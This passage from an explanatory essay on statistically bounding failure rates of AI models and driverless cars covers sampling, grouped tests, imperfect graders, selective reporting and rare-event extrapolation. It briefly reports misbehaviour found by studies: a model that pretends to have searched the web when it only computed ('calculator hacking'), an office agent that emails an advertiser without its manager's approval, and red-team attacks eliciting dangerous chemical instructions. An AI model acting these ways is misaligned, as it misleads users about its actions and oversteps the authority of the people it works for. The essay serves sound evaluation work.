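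Making a separate promise for each kind of form multiplies the size of the test. To promise at most one serious error per 1,000 handwritten forms, the company needs to test 2,995 handwritten forms without a serious error, and it needs the same number for every other kind the promise covers. With ten kinds, one simple way to be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once is to allow each limit only a 0.5% chance of being too low. The company would then need 5,296 forms of each kind without a serious error.

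The company needs fewer extra tests if it only wants to learn more about the rare kinds. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests drawing additional test cases in proportion to the square root of how often each kind occurs. If the company drew all 3,000 documents this way, about 274 would be handwritten. A run with no failures would then bound the failure rate on handwritten forms at about 1.1% instead of 9.5%, while the bound for the whole mix would rise only from 0.100% to 0.109%.

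### Finding faults and measuring a failure rate

Many testers want to find faults, so they don't try to match real use. Software engineers call this debug testing. Acceptance testing instead checks whether a product is good enough to release. Zhao and colleagues say the key difference is whether the test cases come from the operational profile.

Combinatorial testing picks a small set of cases that covers many combinations of features. For the cat and dog classifier, it would include about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, regardless of how common each is in Germany. Coverage measures show how much of a product the tests have exercised, such as the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test activated. Neither approach gives a failure rate, even if the tests reach every neuron and every combination.

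Testers can also choose inputs because they are hard. OpenAI says in its system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* that it built one set of safety tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Someone who used those rates to predict failures in ordinary use would probably overestimate them.

Reweighting can sometimes turn such results into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester has to know how common each kind of input is in use, and the test has to include every kind that customers send. The inputs of each kind must also resemble those in use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this last condition a mathematical assumption, under which the mix of kinds may change between test and use but the results within each kind may not. A set of prompts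 that an earlier model failed on will usually break this condition. For example, if the tester picked the worst 100 of 10,000 handwritten forms, changing the weight given to handwritten forms will not correct the result.

Benchmarks for language models seldom come from random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, of which 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. The review gives the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

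### Scenario-based testing of vehicles

Makers of driverless cars can test them by driving until enough situations have come up by chance, or by staging the dangerous ones. Serious crashes are rare, so relying on chance takes a very large number of miles, and Zhao and colleagues report that the industry prefers staging. In *scenario-based testing*, engineers describe a type of situation, such as another car cutting in ahead, and give a range for each speed and distance. They then run particular cases on a test track, on public roads or, most often, in a simulator.

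Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can say when such testing is complete. There are too many possible combinations to run them all, and measures of how many the tests cover depend on arbitrary choices, such as how to divide a range of speeds into steps. Even full coverage by one of these measures doesn't give a probability of crashing, so the remaining risk is unknown.

They propose to estimate the *probability of failure per scenario*, the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet on the road. As with the documents, engineers multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by that type's share of all scenarios, then add the results. If they have concentrated on the harder cases within a type, they must correct for that too. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds the severity of each crash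 to the calculation and suggests taking the scenario frequencies from data that cars on the road upload.

Staged scenarios can be worse than random ones even at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues show this with algebra, and a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests and have divided driving into 100 types of scenario. One fault causes failures in 10% of cases of a type that makes up 0.1% of driving. If the engineers drew all their tests at random from real driving, they would miss this fault 37% of the time, while 100 staged tests of each type would almost certainly find it. A second fault causes failures in 0.5% of cases of a type that makes up 20% of driving, so it causes ten times as many failures on the road as the first. The staged tests would miss this one 61% of the time, while the random tests would almost certainly find it.

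The proposal depends on frequencies that are hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues list this as an open problem, made harder by new roads and roadworks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits its scenarios to data on human driving. This is a sensible starting point, but other drivers may cut in more often in front of a driverless car that leaves longer gaps.

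Simulators add another source of error. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The simulator fails their check, which requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The check works much less well for rare failures, because a small road sample will usually contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none will appear to match it.

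### Safety benchmarks and real queries

Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. One measure of similarity compared the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. On both, prompts from the same benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (0.18 against 0.057 for words, and 0.19 against 0.055 for meaning). The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

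Prompts written to elicit harmful output are unlikely to resemble ordinary queries. Kaur acknowledges that the collection represents only ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Text similarity is also an indirect measure, because a model could fail equally often on two very different sets of prompts.

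Kaur's other argument, which needs no measurements, is that a clean result on one mix of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another mix unless something links the two. Suppose the document-reading assistant fails only on handwritten forms, but on every one of them. A test with only printed invoices will be clean however long it runs, and the clinic will get an error on every handwritten form. NIST's distinction between a benchmark and the larger population of similar questions does not solve this problem, since that population may also differ from what customers ask.

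A developer may use test prompts that are harder than ordinary ones and infer that a model that passes them will do at least as well in normal use. This linking assumption is often plausible, but it can fail when ordinary use includes situations that nobody thought to test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives some evidence that a random sample of real conversations predicts ordinary use better than hard prompts do. The researchers took a uniform random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply in each, and counted the replies that broke a rule. They compared the results with those from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of misbehavior in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The random sample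 correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected from random guessing.

The random sample predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

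Their largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live service, and much less from changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the live service. A representative sample of conversations is therefore not enough if the tools and settings around the model differ from those in use. The sample left out conversations with file attachments, so its results would be little help to a company that sells a document reader. The forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic sampled, and live traffic may change after release.

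Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. Tool use and longer tasks are scarce in WildChat, and the errors for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to them were about 37 times as large as for the others.

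## What counts as one trial and who judges the result

Suppose the company draws its test documents from customers' paperwork in the right proportions, and the assistant processes 3,000 of them with no recorded error. The formula for clean runs puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 1,000. But the documents came from 120 suppliers, with 25 from each, and every supplier uses one layout for all its invoices. If the assistant reads one of a supplier's invoices correctly, it will probably read the other 24 correctly too, so the test contains fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

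### Test documents that come in groups

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of size *m*,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the next, and 1 if all results in a group are always the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

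Kaur calculates this for prompts written from shared templates. With *m* = 25 and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. The company's 3,000 documents are then equivalent to about 882 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.34%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula gives only a rough answer, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and the formula needs a whole number of independent trials. A *beta-binomial* model is more suitable because it lets the failure rate vary between suppliers, with a spread that matches the correlation. It puts the limit for the company's test at about 0.20%, or 1 in 500. The rough method overestimates the limit in this case, but the company's original limit was still too low by a factor of two. If results within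 a supplier were always identical, the test would amount to 120 trials and the limit would be 2.5%.

The company can't estimate *r* from a test without failures, because the results don't vary. It needs data from earlier versions or similar products. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well such data predict the effect of grouping. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, uses templates to produce many variants of each school mathematics problem. For the small model Qiu tested, results from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

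The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, asks AI systems to fix problems in 12 software projects. The correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the change in spread for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

In groups of 25, a correlation of 0.04 would cut the effective sample size to about half the nominal size, and one of 0.74 would cut it to about 5%, so no default value is safe to assume. Kaur's 0.1 is an illustration, though it is close to what *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found among slightly altered versions of the same simple question. For the twelve best models tested, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20.

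For average scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how closely results within a group agree. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Clustered standard errors don't help when a run has no failures, because they come out as zero.

### Prompts, responses and attacks

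The failure rate in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a response. According to Kaur, the company tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses. The rate per response matters more to users, since responses are what they receive, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

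A guarantee has to use the same unit as the test behind it. If a chatbot fails on one message in 1,000 and its failures are independent, it fails in about 2% of 20-message conversations. A guarantee that it fails in only one conversation in 1,000 would therefore be false.

The count can be off by much more when a human expert attacks a model. If an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. After thirty such campaigns without a success, counting each prompt as a trial would give 3,000 trials and bound the failure rate at 0.1%. The correct count is 30 trials, which bounds the chance that a campaign succeeds at 9.5%.

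Expert attacks can still be good evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 equally well. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result.

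### Success on one try and on every try

Many AI products give different answers to the same request, so a test can run each task several times. Researchers report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, written pass@*k*, and the share that it solves every time, written pass^*k*. If a model succeeds *c* times in *n* runs of a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). *Bank-World* (2026) averages this estimate over 25 banking tasks with eight runs each. For one model, the average falls from 44% with two attempts to 32% with eight.

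Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The prompts form 136 groups of four similar prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of groups would have passed. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts that it got right on some tries. Rerunning the model can help only with the second half. The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier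 model had failed.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are much less consistent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in simulated offices, each lasting a working day. The best agent solved 68% of tasks in a single run. Over three runs, it solved 84% at least once and 50% every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and one model, Kimi-K3, solved 94% at least once but only 18% every time.

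It isn't clear how fast consistency is improving. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose a great deal. The newest models they tested date from mid-2026. Consistency rose faster in later models on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude Fable 5.1 got every answer right in 50% of groups of 16 answers, and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 74%.

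The right figure for a guarantee depends on how the customer uses the product. The single-try rate suits a customer who sends each invoice through the assistant once, while pass^*k* suits one who has an agent repeat the same job every morning. The rate of at least one success in *k* tries is useful only if someone can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no damage. In one of the office tasks, the best agent emailed an advertiser to offer a replacement slot without the sales manager's approval in two runs out of three, and it couldn't unsend the email.

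Repeated runs also don't replace new documents. If the company runs 150 documents 20 times each without an error, it has 3,000 results. But if success depends entirely on the document, it has only 150 trials and a limit of 2.0%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that published scores for agents too often rest on a single run.

### Graders that miss failures

All these calculations assume that the *grader*, the person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure, is always right. Statisticians describe a grader by its *sensitivity* (Se), the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp), the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the expected share of flagged outputs is

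*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

a relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to models that grade other models.

If a grader misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, *q* is half of *p*. Zero flagged failures in 3,000 documents bounds the flagged rate at 1 in 1,000 but the true failure rate at only 1 in 500. The company would need about 6,000 documents with no flagged failures to support its promise.

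The company would also need to know that the grader misses only half of the errors. Suppose it plants 20 known errors and the grader catches ten. With such a small sample, the true share the grader catches could be as low as 27%. If the company allows a 2.5% chance of being wrong about that share and another 2.5% for the clean run, it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 in 220.

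Models that grade without detailed instructions can be very lenient. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of things the agent had to do and avoid. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. In 39% of the lapses they let through, the grader described the forbidden act and approved of it. With the written list, a model grader agreed with human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs. In all eight disagreements, the model passed a run that the reviewers had failed, so the agents' published scores are probably a little too high.

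A grader also needs to see what the product did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, in records of agents working on patient files. Six models then graded the faulty runs and the correct originals. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged about 56% of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the patient data, they flagged under 10% of the correct runs, and the rate for faulty runs was about 75 percentage points higher than for correct ones.

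The benchmark's own grading program passed all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had removed a required laboratory check. Model graders combined with a stricter rule-based program caught 97% of the planted errors. They would probably catch a smaller share in real use, because the stricter program's rules cover many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri chose to plant.

Sometimes a grader notices a failure but the test result does not reflect it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, though human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the check did not use the grading model's scores. It based its result only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

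### Correcting for the grader's errors

When a grader flags some failures, the equation for *q* can be solved for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity, both estimated from a sample with known correct labels.

The correction is hard to use on rare failures. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity flags 30 of 3,000 documents. The estimated failure rate is 0.63% if the grader's specificity is 99.5%, but zero if it is 99%, because false alarms would then account for all 30 flags. The company would have to measure specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell these cases apart.

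A simpler solution is to have people check the 30 flagged documents. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed errors, which are among the other 2,970. If 1 in 2,000 of those contains an error, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 14% chance of finding one. Planting errors gives a faster estimate of sensitivity, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when the grader does little better than chance (Se + Sp close to 1). Reusing one model's calibration for another also assumes that the grader behaves the same way with both. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a grader that flags too much, and the paper reports corrected rates only as a check on its main results.

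Zhang and colleagues add that no correction can recover the true failure rate when a grader flags nothing. The rate can still be given an upper limit if the grader's sensitivity is known to be well above zero, as with the grader that catches half of all failures. The coffee brand's automatic check might never flag such defects, so it can't provide a limit, however many conversations it passes.

Published figures often omit information that readers need to interpret them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behavior. To turn the number of flagged sessions into a limit, a reader must also know how often the reviewing model misses such behavior. Kelly and colleagues had a second model recheck the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it rated only about 3% as possibly acceptable.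 The grader was therefore seldom too harsh, but the recheck did not measure how often the grader accepted wrong answers.

The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### Choosing which result to report

A company can count and grade every test correctly and still mislead customers by publishing only the test that went well. Testing many versions, like retraining and retesting until one passes, gives the company more chances of a lucky clean run. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and each is tested on its own 2,995 fresh documents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If the company sells that version and reports only its test, customers see a clean run and a limit that looks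 sound.

If the 5% risk were split across all 20 tests, as with separate promises for ten kinds of form, the requirement would rise to 5,989 clean documents per version. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a correction of this kind to every comparison, including those the user would prefer not to report. A buyer who sees one result can't make the correction, because only the company knows how many tests it ran.

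Reusing a test after a repair is worse. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will make about three errors on 2,995 documents. If engineers correct its handling of those three documents and run the same test again, it will pass, but its failure rate on new documents will have hardly changed, and the repair may have introduced new errors. The second run shows only that the engineers fixed three known problems, so it doesn't support the promise.

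Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 test documents were in the assistant's training data, and it reads those correctly because it has seen the answers. A run with no errors then contains at most 1,800 useful trials, and the limit is 1 in 600. The company can make this adjustment only if it knows which documents leaked. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept the other 432 private to reduce this risk.

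### Fixed plans, sealed tests and outside testers

Kaur proposes that developers register a plan before they decide whether to release a model. The plan would state the kinds of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the rule for passing. For the document-reading assistant, it would also have to state how many documents may come from one supplier, how many times the assistant will read each one, and who grades the results.

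The plan can allow for retests. The company could divide its 5% chance of a false pass among successive attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each one after that. The total stays below 5% however many attempts the company makes. The first test needs 3,688 clean documents, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073, and each test must use new documents. Each additional attempt therefore needs about 700 more documents than the one before.

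Kaur also wants independent bodies to hold test sets under controlled access. A test set stays secret only if the developer can't keep the questions. This is hard to ensure when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because every question passes through them. A tester can forbid the developer by contract from keeping the questions, or retire each set after one use.

Outside testers have less reason than the manufacturer to stop at a favourable result or excuse a doubtful output. But related documents are still not independent when outsiders test them, and outside testers may rely on the same kind of model grader. Their independence also helps little if the manufacturer can choose which of their reports to publish. A company that hires 20 testers and publishes only a favourable report has the same 64% chance of passing as one that runs all 20 tests itself.

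## Failures too rare to appear in a feasible test

A test of about 3,000 documents with no serious errors supports a limit of one serious error per 1,000, and most companies can afford a test of that size. Products that can kill people need far lower limits. Aircraft engineers use a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and some researchers want to apply the same limit to AI.

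By the rule of three, a company that wants to show at 95% confidence that its product fails no more than once per billion hours must run it for three billion hours without a failure. One machine would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines in parallel would need 34. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Butler and Finelli's example was a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour, a rate ten times lower. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

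Some products can run much faster in a test than in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to do so, could reach this level in about 1.3 years. A flight computer already handles ten inputs a second in service, so its test can't be sped up this way. The document-reading assistant could process three billion documents in 35 days at a thousand a second, but checking the results at one minute per document would take one person 5,700 years without a break. A model could grade them faster, but the limit would then depend on the share of errors it catches.

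Engineers have tried to avoid long tests by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would claim a failure rate more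 than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A company that has one AI model check another's work also faces the risk that both will fail together.

### What a clean record predicts

A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record says about a much longer future. Suppose that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

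∫(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup> d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When *m* equals *n*, this is just over one half. After 3,000 clean documents, the company therefore has an even chance of another 3,000 without a serious error, a 9% chance of 30,000 and a 0.3% chance of a million. To be 95% sure of a clean million, it would first need about 19 million clean documents.

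A more realistic prior would improve these odds, but the improvement would come from the prior, not the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, cites the 1993 paper's example of airliners. Their flights before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had in a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.

### Counting the evidence from before the test

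Nobody should put a driverless car on public roads without already having some evidence that it is safe. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can use that evidence, but it needs a complete prior distribution. Engineers rarely know enough to supply one, and the parts they make up can determine the result. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

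Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply this to fatal accidents. They imagine a company that aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The engineers state a probability *θ* that the car has met this goal. For a test without fatalities, the least favourable prior assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that any other car is only just worse than a human driver. After *n* clean miles, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

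*θe*<sup>−*nε*</sup> / (*θe*<sup>−*nε*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)*e*<sup>−*np*</sup>)

where *ε* is the goal and *p* is the human rate.

If the engineers start 90% confident that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a fatality bring the probability to 95%. If they start 10% confident, they need 476 million. The standard confidence calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. By this formula, the conservative method requires fewer miles than the standard one only if the engineers start at least about 50% confident that their car is 100 times as safe as a person.

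The 69 million miles only raise the probability from 90% to 95%, and engineers who began at 95% would not have to drive at all. The claim therefore depends mainly on the evidence for the initial 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests where that evidence could come from. A car might have a simple backup system that stops it without using machine learning, and engineers could verify that system by conventional methods. They could also look at how many similar systems, checked in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. Strigini, who worked on both papers, still considers strong claims hard to prove.

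No number of fatality-free miles can support a limit below the engineers' goal, because the engineers stated no belief about lower rates. A death during the test also greatly increases the miles needed. To support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles, while a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable prior after a death, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. The number of miles depends on how close to perfect the engineers think a car could be, and they have to defend that belief too.

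The method is more practical when the promised limit on the error rate is less strict. If the maker of the document-reading assistant can justify 90% confidence that its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then processing about 830 documents without an error gives a 95% probability that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The zero-failure test needs 2,995 error-free documents for the same limit.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

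*Importance sampling* extends the reweighting that a tester uses after testing extra handwritten forms. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and a driverless car hits the child in 1% of these cases. If the car has no other kind of accident, it has one per ten million trips. Engineers who sampled trips at random would need 500 million to see about 50 accidents.

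In a simulator, the engineers can make the child appear on half of all trips. Ten thousand simulated trips then also produce about 50 accidents. Because the child appears 50,000 times as often as in reality, each accident counts as 1/50,000 of an accident. The weighted total is 0.001 accidents in 10,000 trips, which is again one in ten million. The simulator reduces the number of trips needed by a factor of 50,000.

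This works only if the engineers have oversampled the kinds of trips on which accidents happen. About 5,000 of the simulated trips are ordinary ones, which appear half as often as in reality, so an accident on one of them counts double. One such accident would raise the estimate from one in ten million to about one in 5,000. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, object to importance sampling because a few heavily weighted samples can distort the whole estimate. Even 5,000 ordinary trips without an accident would only bound the accident rate on such trips at about 1 in 1,700, so the engineers need some other reason to believe that ordinary trips are safe.

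In some more elaborate versions, software learns from earlier runs which cases to oversample. In others, engineers split a rare accident into a chain of likelier steps, such as a short gap, then a very short gap, then a collision, and estimate the probability of each step given the one before. Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that such methods typically report a single estimate or an interval that is accurate only for very large samples. A guarantee needs a limit on the failure probability that holds for the number of runs actually made.

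The estimate also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated brakes work too well and the car hits the child in only 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, the estimated accident rate is ten times too low. Running more simulated trips makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. When Zhao, Salako and colleagues wrote their paper, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If trips average ten miles, 20 million road miles would include about 20 cases of a child running out, which is too few to tell whether the car hits the child in 1% of cases or 0.1%.

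### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can learn more from each trial if they record how close it came to failure. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it, and that chance varies by request.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the worst case among many queries from a much smaller test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger number of queries. The curve's shape comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that shows that the upper tails of many different distributions have similar shapes.

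As a simplified example, suppose that the worst query in 100 produces the behavior once in 10<sup>6</sup> answers, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce the behavior about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

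Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. These figures mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is often tiny. The forecasts were much closer in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word.

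They also tried fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores of all the test queries. This underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. When they predicted how common high-risk queries would be, the tail method was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Most queries are nowhere near the extreme, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the middle of the distribution.

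The experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries being forecast, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to the model's answers. The forecasts have no confidence level, so a developer can use them to find problems before release but can't turn them into a 95% confidence limit.

### Proving part of the input space safe

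A test can be much shorter if engineers can prove that most inputs never cause a failure. Ray and Thakkar's software, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions by following the program's branches. In one example, a safety monitor returns "safe" for every input below 50, and such inputs make up 99.43% of use. An automated solver proves that these inputs all take the same path through the program. DiSE then samples only from the other 0.57%, which makes each run 176 times as informative.

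If the unproved region makes up a share *w* of use, and the program fails on a fraction *p<sub>R</sub>* of it, the overall failure rate is *w* × *p<sub>R</sub>*. Showing at 95% confidence that this rate is at most *τ* takes about 3*w*/*τ* runs without a failure. For a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>, sampling alone takes three billion runs. A proof covering all but 0.1% of use reduces this to three million, and one covering all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000.

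Those savings are calculations, but Ray and Thakkar also measured some. In one experiment, they used DiSE to test whether the rate of overloads, about 0.67%, was above or below a promised threshold. This took about 520 runs, however close the threshold was to the true rate. When the two were 0.05 percentage points apart, plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs. The advantage was less clear on 126 programs from a software-verification competition. DiSE did better than plain sampling on 64 of them and worse on 62, although it found the exact rate for 59.

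The calculation assumes that the engineers know the operational profile exactly. If the unproved region turns out to make up 0.2% of use instead of 0.1%, the limit doubles. Ray and Thakkar leave this uncertainty for future work.

Their programs are also small and conventional. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) explain in *Towards Robust LLMs* that the time needed to prove properties of a neural network can grow exponentially with its size. The method they use to get an exact count of failures works only for networks of around 300 neurons.

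A maker may instead be able to prove that the ordinary code around a model prevents some failures. Suppose the document-reading assistant's output goes to a payment program. If an invoice has a purchase order, the program pays it automatically only when the amount and payee match the order. For the 0.1% of invoices without a purchase order, the program relies on the assistant. If engineers prove that the program never pays an invoice that fails to match its purchase order, and the purchase orders are correct, wrong payments can come only from that 0.1%. The company can then support a limit of one wrong payment per million invoices with 3,000 clean trials on invoices without purchase orders. Without the proof, it would need three million clean trials.

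### Levy and Perl's certificate

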